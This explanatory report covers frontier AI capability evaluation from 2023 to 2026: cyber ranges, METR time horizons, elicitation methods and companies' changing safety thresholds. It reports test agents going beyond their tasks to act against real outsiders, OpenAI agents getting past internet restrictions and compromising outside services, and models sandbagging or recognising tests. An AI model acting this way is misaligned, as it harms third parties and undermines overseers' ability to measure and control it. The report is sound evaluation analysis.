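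AISI tried to close some of this gap with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers. In its range "The Last Ones", the agent must extract data from a protected internal database on a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and testers score the agent by how far it gets.

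AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives the latest results from the ranges. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to show that Mythos Preview was better at it. If the two models had equal ability, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before.

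The ranges require the long sequence of steps that contests lack, but the agent starts with access to an undefended network. In early 2025, Ghanem described defensive tools as part of AISI's plans, but more than a year later AISI was still working on adding active defences. Completing a range therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack on a small, undefended network. This is a serious ability, but AISI wrote that it could not say how this would carry over to defended systems.

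Ranges, which test long attacks, can also rank a model differently from short capture-the-flag exercises. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short exercises, which put it four months behind the leading models. On the ranges it performed only about as well as the older Opus 4.5, which put it seven months behind.

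### METR's time horizon

Anthropic's 2023 policy described its autonomy tasks by how long an expert would need to complete them, 2 to 8 hours. In March 2025, METR turned this way of describing difficulty into a general measure of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate.

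METR's researchers began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Picking out which of four files was a script, for example, took three seconds. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people finished in 30 minutes and two hours, the length would be √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

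AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and h is the agent's time horizon. The number β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the part in brackets is 0, and σ(0) is one half, so the agent has a 50% chance of success.

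Suppose an agent's horizon is one hour and β is 0.86 (using natural logarithms), which makes its 80% horizon five times shorter, in the middle of the range METR found. The curve then predicts:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take people an hour, though the agent itself may finish in minutes. Its chance of completing any particular one-hour task can be far from even, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models. The agent might complete the same half of the tasks every time and always fail the rest.

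On this measure, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would move all the models' horizons in the same direction.

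Most question sets are useful for only a year or two before models score near the top, and nobody can compare a score on an old set with a score on a new one. Measuring tasks by how long they take people allowed METR to place GPT-2 and o3 on one scale. It also made the results easy to understand, perhaps too easy, because the time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. When METR tried its own internal coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that took a contractor eight hours could take a maintainer between about half an hour and an hour and a half. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

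METR set most task lengths by averaging the times of successful human attempts only, but just 286 of the 558 human attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. If slower people gave up on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and a model that completed them would seem less capable than it is.

Tasks can get longer by the same multiple without getting harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady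 doubling time can hide changes in how quickly models improved.

### Why half?

The 50% figure is mainly a statistical convenience. Near the midpoint of the curve, an agent often succeeds and often fails, which makes that point easier to estimate than the ends. Estimating the horizon at a high success rate takes much more data. If an agent attempts 20 tasks of similar length, a single badly written task could lower its success rate from 95% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues said they had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

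They did measure an 80% horizon, which doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, but was four to six times shorter. The choice of success rate has little effect on how fast models seem to be improving, but a large effect on how capable a given model looks. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter and both horizons double every seven months, models would reach a given task length at 80% success about 16 months after reaching it at 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also drew attention to the gap between the two horizons.

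The right success rate for judging danger depends on the threat. Someone who can try repeatedly and see at once whether an attempt worked may need only a model that succeeds one time in ten, the rate Anthropic accepted in 2023. The agent in the table would exceed that rate across the whole 2-to-8-hour range of Anthropic's tasks, although its headline figure would be only one hour. A reader who compared one hour with 2 to 8 hours could wrongly conclude that the model was well short of Anthropic's trigger.

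A long attack without human help, by contrast, requires high reliability, because a failure at any point may end it. If a model had to complete 32 consecutive steps without a retry, it would need about a 98% chance of success at each step to finish half the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 19% of the time. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but they show why a 50% horizon is a poor measure of what a model can do unattended. Publishing the whole curve of success rate against task length would be more useful in both cases than publishing any single point on it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with plots of the underlying results.

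The curve also may not describe every kind of task. METR could score all of its original tasks automatically, and AI training has been most effective on work that can be scored this way. Models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback, though they improved at a similar rate on both kinds.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. Progress continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026)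 relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The difference between the two kinds of task suggests that the original measure tracked technical execution better than the full range of abilities an autonomous system would need, such as deciding which plan was worth pursuing.

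### Running out of long tasks

AISI built its cyber version of the measure from short, self-contained exercises in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in websites. It timed experts on just over a third of the exercises and used experts' time estimates for the rest. Unlike METR, it used 80% as its main success rate. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

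In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the revision raises growth from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

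Other evidence supports rapid growth. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon for software doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, conducted with ten security professionals, that found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. These estimates are not fully independent, since all three use METR's method. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares completion rates directly, without a fitted curve. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025.

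AISI's estimate is weakest at the top of the scale. Its longest task took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and completed the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. When AISI removed that limit for every task, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

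Six tasks are too few to establish how reliable such a model is. A model that could complete 80% of all tasks of this length would have a 26% chance of completing all six in a random sample. A model with a perfect score could therefore have an 80% horizon close to the length of those tasks, or one many times longer. Repeating the same six tasks would not help much, because the uncertainty is about how the model would do on tasks that AISI does not have.

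METR had run into the same problem months earlier. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra noted that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses.

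Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to make. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work if they all succeed, and produces only one point on the curve. Capture-the-flag exercises were originally useful because contests had already produced both the tasks and the human times. But contests rarely last for weeks, so they stop providing tasks at about the length where autonomous hacking becomes most worrying.

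In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks offensive cyber abilities. The argument needs evidence that rules those abilities out, which a test no longer provides once the best models pass it every time. AISI said that it was building harder ranges, but it may have fewer new models to test on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the two companies would not give AISI access to their new models.

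### Test agents with internet access

In 2023 ARC Evals supervised every run of its web-browsing agents. Later testers often gave hacking agents internet access too, since a real attacker would have it and an agent might need to download a tool or look something up. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models web search in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse. The risk of allowing internet access seemed small at the time, because models that could not solve a 12-minute exercise were unlikely to do much damage outside the test.

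In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking task 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a member of the public was suspicious and careful. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

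The overall rate was 8%, but it differed widely between models. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Open internet access made these rates hard to interpret, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the companies' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do, and it described both choices as common practice. Agents at other organisations reached real systems in different ways. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that agents at OpenAI got past restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and compromised four outside services. According to Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet*, Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation, but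 a badly configured test had connected them to the live internet. The security company Irregular also blamed a setup error, which its chief executive said it had fixed the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

Only AISI's case was a deliberate default. AISI wrote that the risk had been acceptable with earlier models and that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This fits the pattern Arthur thought most common, in which a sound choice outlasts the conditions that justified it. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew of the alternative and how to apply it, and the difficulty of switching does not explain the delay.

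It also changed course quickly. AISI stopped the affected tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume, with three changes:

- **Internet access:** tighter controls, with staff having to justify access each time instead of granting it by default.
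- **Monitoring:** systems that watch a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. In July, AISI's general security monitoring had noticed the problem only after the fact.
- **Test design:** an assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

The last check responds to an error in some of the July runs, where faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the task. In 2024, Cybench had included a working solution with every exercise for a similar reason. The error only partly explains what happened, because some agents with correct instructions also acted against outsiders. In a follow-up later in October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. OpenAI also said it would review outside testers' requests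 for internet access, CyberScoop reported.

The new controls make the tests less like a real attack. An agent that cannot download a tool or read about a recently discovered flaw may fail at something it could do with an ordinary connection, so its failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Complete isolation, which some of the experts Alspach interviewed thought might be necessary, would make the tests the least realistic. Testers can stock a closed network with tools and saved web pages, but they then have to guess what the agent will need, much as ARC Evals had to guess which of GPT-4's mistakes further training would fix. Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. AISI could estimate the difference by running older, less capable models on the same range with and without open access, under the new monitoring.

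## How hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities, 2023–2026

Elicitation matters most when a developer uses a low score as evidence of safety, since the model may have failed the test only because the testers did not bring out its ability.

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and that a model without the ability would always fail the test. If their methods would reveal the ability 95% of the time, a failed test lowers that chance to about 1%. If their methods would reveal it only half the time, a failed test lowers it only to about 11%.

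### Refusals, agent software and repeated tries

Testers usually start by using a version of the model that does not refuse, as in some of the biology trials. One reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals with a jailbreak or basic fine-tuning.

Small choices about prompts, tools and agent software can lower a model's scores as well as raise them. When METR ran two publicly available agent programs in 2024, both did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple agent using the same model. *Agents are under-elicited* (2026) describes changes to prompts and software that roughly doubled agents' scores on optimisation tasks. Some of the gain came from getting agents to keep working, since by default they stopped with much of their allowance unused.

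Repeated tries matter because a model may succeed only occasionally. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model completed the 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

Testers need many tries to rule out a low success rate. After ten straight failures, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers need 29 straight failures to rule out a 10% rate, the level Anthropic worried about in 2023, and 299 to rule out a 1% rate.

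Extra tries help an attacker less when the attacker can't tell which one worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured the difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Letting models submit more than one answer raised their scores by 25 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not.

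### Early estimates of the gap

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure all such methods on one scale. They defined a method's "compute-equivalent gain" as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the method.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
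|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Fine-tuning it to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Using a trained checker to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

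Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Gains of this size were a problem for Anthropic's 6x safety buffer, which was measured in nearly the same unit. One new technique worth 20x on a dangerous task would more than use up the buffer, although many of these gains apply only to particular kinds of task. Some large gains also cost more than the 1% Anthropic's definition allowed for, as the last row shows.

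Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on results from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. They could often calculate only a minimum gain, and they had little confidence in any single figure. They also didn't know how far the gains from different methods would add up.

In March 2024, METR measured how much further training and better tools improved GPT-4's performance on 195 mostly harmless tasks, such as fixing servers and answering research questions. An agent using the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them. With the version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, the success rate rose to 30%, an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised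 the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

METR drew the tentative, fairly reassuring conclusion that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders cannot easily make it much more capable. It had spent only a day or two improving the raw model's agent, which may have exaggerated the first gain. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's own service, which may have reduced the second. METR also found that its agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but this finding did not hold up over time.

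### Larger token budgets

A token budget limits how much a model can read and write during one attempt. For years, raising it mostly increased the cost, because agents lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that this changed with models released since November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

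On the 32-step simulated attack, Mythos Preview was still making progress at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. That limit is 200 times the number of tokens at which METR's agents had stopped improving two years earlier, though METR's tasks were much easier.

McFadyen and colleagues found that the effect of raising the token limit varies greatly from one test to another. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that people already ran with a large budget, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. Scores on a medical test also barely changed. Hacking tests were among the most sensitive to the limit, and all ten models tested on capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally gained the most from large budgets, so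 a test that keeps its old limit may understate progress more with each generation.

Even in hacking, a larger budget does not always raise scores much. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget hardly helped one model on Cybench, perhaps because it used the extra tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Cybench scores do rise with spending, but that on a test of defensive security work the best model cost less to run than some weaker ones. Testers therefore have to plot the success rate against the budget for each model and test. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

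### How the settings can decide the result

The limit on a model's output can change its test result, as a harmless engineering test in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) shows. A model limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs, and it often reached the limit before it had written anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62. If the threshold had been success in half of all runs, the model would have been far below it with the lower limit and just above it with the higher one.

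The number of tries can matter as much. AISI illustrates its argument with an imaginary model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If success rises steadily with each doubling, the rate at 10 million is 17.5%. Suppose a company's threshold is solving half of a set of equally hard tasks, and a task counts as solved if any try succeeds. The chance of solving a task in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate for one try, which gives:

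| Token budget per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10 million | 18% | 62% | 85% |
| 50 million | 30% | 83% | 97% |

The model scores below the threshold in five of these nine cells and above it in four. A company could honestly report any one of these scores, and a reader could not interpret it without knowing the settings.

In the table, five tries at 10 million tokens solve twice as many tasks as one try at 50 million, using the same total. But real tasks differ in difficulty, and restarting does not help with those that need a long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten shorter attempts, the average score rose by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but by only 3 on FrontierMath, where several of the newest models did worse with the shorter attempts.

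### From a share of training cost to a realistic attacker

Anthropic's first policy counted what a model could do after extra work that cost less than 1% as much as training it. In October 2024 the company replaced that figure with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", saying it had found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. The more detailed May 2025 version required Anthropic to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Testers had to assume that attackers could jailbreak or steal the model. They also had to use versions without safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

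The change makes sense because a share of training cost has little to do with what an attacker can afford. Davidson and colleagues cited an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, so 1% would have been $500,000, far more than a lone amateur could spend and far less than a government could. The percentage also covered only the cost of improving a model, not the cost of running it, which rises with larger budgets and repeated tries. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum likewise advised developers to match their effort to what relevant attackers could realistically achieve.

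The old figure was easier to check because an auditor needed only the model's training cost and the testers' spending. To check the new standard, an auditor also has to know who might attack, how skilled they are, what they would spend and which techniques they could find, and nobody can observe most of that. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard. Outsiders could comment, but they often had little information because companies disclose their elicitation methods unevenly.

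Anthropic had stated that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected this in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better methods were unlikely to make them reach those thresholds. That may well have been true of the models of 2024. But estimating a model's distance from a threshold requires knowing roughly what better elicitation would add, and the small gain METR measured was among the few pieces of evidence for that.

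Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, sets no standard for elicitation. Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case that its models are dangerous, including through capability tests. Over three years, the requirement changed from a number to a comparison with attackers, and then to a general promise. Each change made the requirement easier to adapt to new methods, but also made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company had broken it.

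### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators could supply the missing check if they had enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels for describing what they get:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information from the company | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
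| AL1 | Send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning or a non-refusing version | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see some of its internal values | Substantial | Large improvements in ability |
| AL3 | See and change its internal workings | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

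Companies' frameworks link releases to test results, so many of the most important tests would call for AL3 by the last criterion. But Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators mostly get AL1-style access to the model, limited information that they often cannot verify, and days instead of weeks. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

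A week is enough for some kinds of elicitation. An evaluator with enough computing power could run hundreds of attempts in parallel with a large token budget. Writing new agent software, fixing a faulty test or fine-tuning for a particular skill takes longer, and Charnock and colleagues thought that evaluators with three weeks or less would usually lack time for it.

An evaluator with AL1 access could not meet the 1% standard, which requires fine-tuning and knowledge of the training cost. Whether it could meet the other standard depends on the attacker. An attacker who can only use the public product has to get past its safeguards, so an evaluator with a non-refusing version starts ahead, though the attacker has months to catch up. An attacker who has stolen the model can retrain it and study its internals for as long as they like, so an evaluator who spends a week sending prompts learns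 little about what that attacker could achieve.

Companies have reasons to limit access. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or inspect its internal values could leak trade secrets or ways around its safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and on-site work. They acknowledge that a longer test can delay a release, and that the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply.

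### Models that recognise a test

Testers who give a model more tries, a larger budget or better tools are assuming that it uses the ability it has. If it is deliberately failing, 299 failures in a row are no better evidence that it lacks the ability than one failure. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that a misaligned model at a later safety level might know enough about its situation to hide its abilities in some tests.

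By 2025, ordinary testing advice covered the possibility that a model was deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". The Frontier Model Forum told developers to check whether sandbagging explained a low score, and to look more closely when a model did unexpectedly badly. Charnock and colleagues cite a case from the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found low rates of deception but was concerned that the model may have recognised the tests.

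That concern was about the model's behaviour and is not evidence that it hid an ability. Recognising a test is enough to make a measurement of honesty unreliable, but it makes a measurement of ability unreliable only if the model also has a reason to fail. A company that relies on both kinds of test should therefore usually trust its ability scores more than its honesty scores.

Testers can look for hidden ability by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, although that reasoning may leave out some of what affects its answer. They can also fine-tune the model on the task, which may bring out an ability that prompting did not. With AL3 access, they can alter the model's internal workings directly. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered abilities that testers had missed when they looked only at inputs and outputs. Outside evaluators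 seldom have the access that the most promising methods need.

Anthropic has also changed the conclusions it is willing to draw. In its 2026 policy, it says it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own standard for misaligned models, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It expects the case for safety to rest at first on a model's limited abilities, and later also on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about how the model behaves. For the most capable systems, it recommends that developers consider whether AI has tampered with much of the key evidence.

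### The case for limited effort

Developers argue that unlimited elicitation would be slow, expensive and misleading. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results are worrying. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to work thoroughly or improve their methods, so it switched to every six months. A test can also exaggerate the danger if it gives a model help that no real attacker would have, and a company might then restrict a useful product for no benefit.

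*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* raises a different objection, that public testing strong enough to avoid false confidence also shows everyone how to get more out of a model. Testers can partly avoid this problem by publishing their scores and settings while keeping their best methods private, but this makes their work harder to check.

The cost argument is weaker for computing than for staff. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average, so ten tries at each of 100 tasks would cost around $10,000. An ordinary criminal could afford ten tries at one task. Anyone arguing from what realistic attackers can do also has to allow for time, because a company tests for a few weeks, while attackers can use every technique the public discovers in the months after release. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this and recommends leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating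 results as valid for a limited time.

Irregular has proposed choosing a token budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure should fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless attempts, and a tester can look for the lowest point. The method saves money, but it can set the limit too low for a safety test. If a try by AISI's imaginary model costs $10 at 50 million tokens and proportionally less at smaller budgets, a success costs about $8 at the smallest budget, $11 at the middle one and $33 at the largest. A tester using this method would choose the smallest budget, where a single try succeeds only 5% of the time, but an attacker who wanted to break into one particular company would hardly be put off by paying $33.

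## What happened when models reached the thresholds, 2024–2026

Anthropic kept the exact numbers in its 2023 policy for thirteen months. By May 2025, when it could no longer show that a new model was safely below its biological threshold, it had replaced most of those numbers with written arguments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty with biology within weeks of Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic also gave up its general promise to stop if its safeguards fell short.

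### The rules Anthropic replaced in October 2024

Version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic gives its reasons in a changelog at the end of the current policy:

| Rule in 2023 | Rule from October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the autonomy test requires stronger safeguards | Reaching a similar level is a "checkpoint" that requires more testing and faster preparation | Models at that level would not need ASL-3 safeguards |
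| Tests and pass marks set in advance | A written case that the model is far enough below each threshold | Fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too strict, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one |
| Retest every three months | Retest every six months | Frequent rounds left too little time for thorough tests and better methods |
| 6x safety buffer | Informal forecasts of how far scores might rise | The science could not support a precise buffer |
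| Count gains from extra work costing under 1% of training | Match the effort expected of real attackers | Specific methods go out of date |

In explaining why it dropped the 6x buffer, Anthropic effectively admitted that the figure never had a firm basis. It kept the 4x interval for retesting, which it had never explained either. It also reused the range of 2 to 8 hours, which it had partly estimated for five provisional tasks. The new checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks of that length.

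Replacing fixed tests with a written case put the burden of proof on Anthropic. To keep a model under ASL-2, it now had to identify the likely threats, show by testing that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that its testers had tried hard enough, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. If it could not do all this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. In 2023 a model passed the safety check by failing enough tasks, but now a failure counted only if Anthropic could explain why it was informative.

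That was a stricter standard of evidence, but outsiders could no longer calculate how often it would miss a dangerous model, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would judge each case.

### Did the thresholds loosen as models approached them?

Critics of Anthropic have argued that it relaxed its requirements when they became inconvenient. The dates give them some support.

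The earliest dispute concerned the five placeholder tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had already replaced them in its latest round of testing, although under one reading of the old policy it needed to amend the policy first. Anthropic considered the new tasks a better measure of the same ability, which is plausible, and it had said from the start that the tasks would change. But the published tasks were the only ones outsiders could have used to check the company's work, and Anthropic told them about the change only after making it.

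The autonomy threshold itself rose a long way:

| Policy | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Passing at least half of five tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours |
| October 2024 | Doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |

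METR's time horizons give a rough idea of when a model would have triggered Anthropic's original 2023 rule. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The curve used earlier implies that o3 would succeed in about a fifth of its attempts at an eight-hour task. A model with that success rate on all five of Anthropic's tasks would trigger the rule about 99% of the time. This is only an estimate, because METR's tasks were mostly ordinary software work and Anthropic's were mostly hacking. It suggests that Anthropic dropped the rule about half a year before leading models would have triggered it.

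The change probably made little practical difference at first, because Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 over concerns about biological risks. Its argument about the old threshold also has some merit. A model that completes a few hacking exercises once in ten tries is far less capable than one that can support itself on the internet while people try to stop it.

Two changes in the spring of 2025 are harder to separate from the approaching launch of Claude Opus 4. On 31 March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Under the promise, Anthropic would have had to define the ASL-4 tests before it had an ASL-3 model, which it released less than two months later.

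On 14 May, eight days before that release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The threats it covered had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and they now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few skilled employees. This account of the threat is reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive a year earlier, when the company had less to gain from it.

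Some revisions added constraints on Anthropic. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that would substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Companies tend to examine a rule closely only when they have to apply it, so some changes are to be expected as models approach a threshold. But outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one if the company writes both the rule and the reason for changing it.

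### From "it lacks this ability" to "we cannot rule it out"

In 2024 companies still justified releasing a model by arguing that it could not do enough harm, as OpenAI did for o1-preview. In its October policy, Anthropic planned for when that argument would no longer hold. It predicted in a footnote that there would be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk.

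That period had begun by May 2025, when Anthropic added ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer justify ASL-2.

OpenAI used similar reasoning on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability and activated the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked and reduced the framework to two levels, "High" and "Critical", so it could no longer rate a model "Medium", as it had rated o1-preview.

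Google DeepMind had placed early-warning levels below its thresholds, so it could report a concern without saying that a model had crossed a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for cyberattacks in the spring of 2025. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

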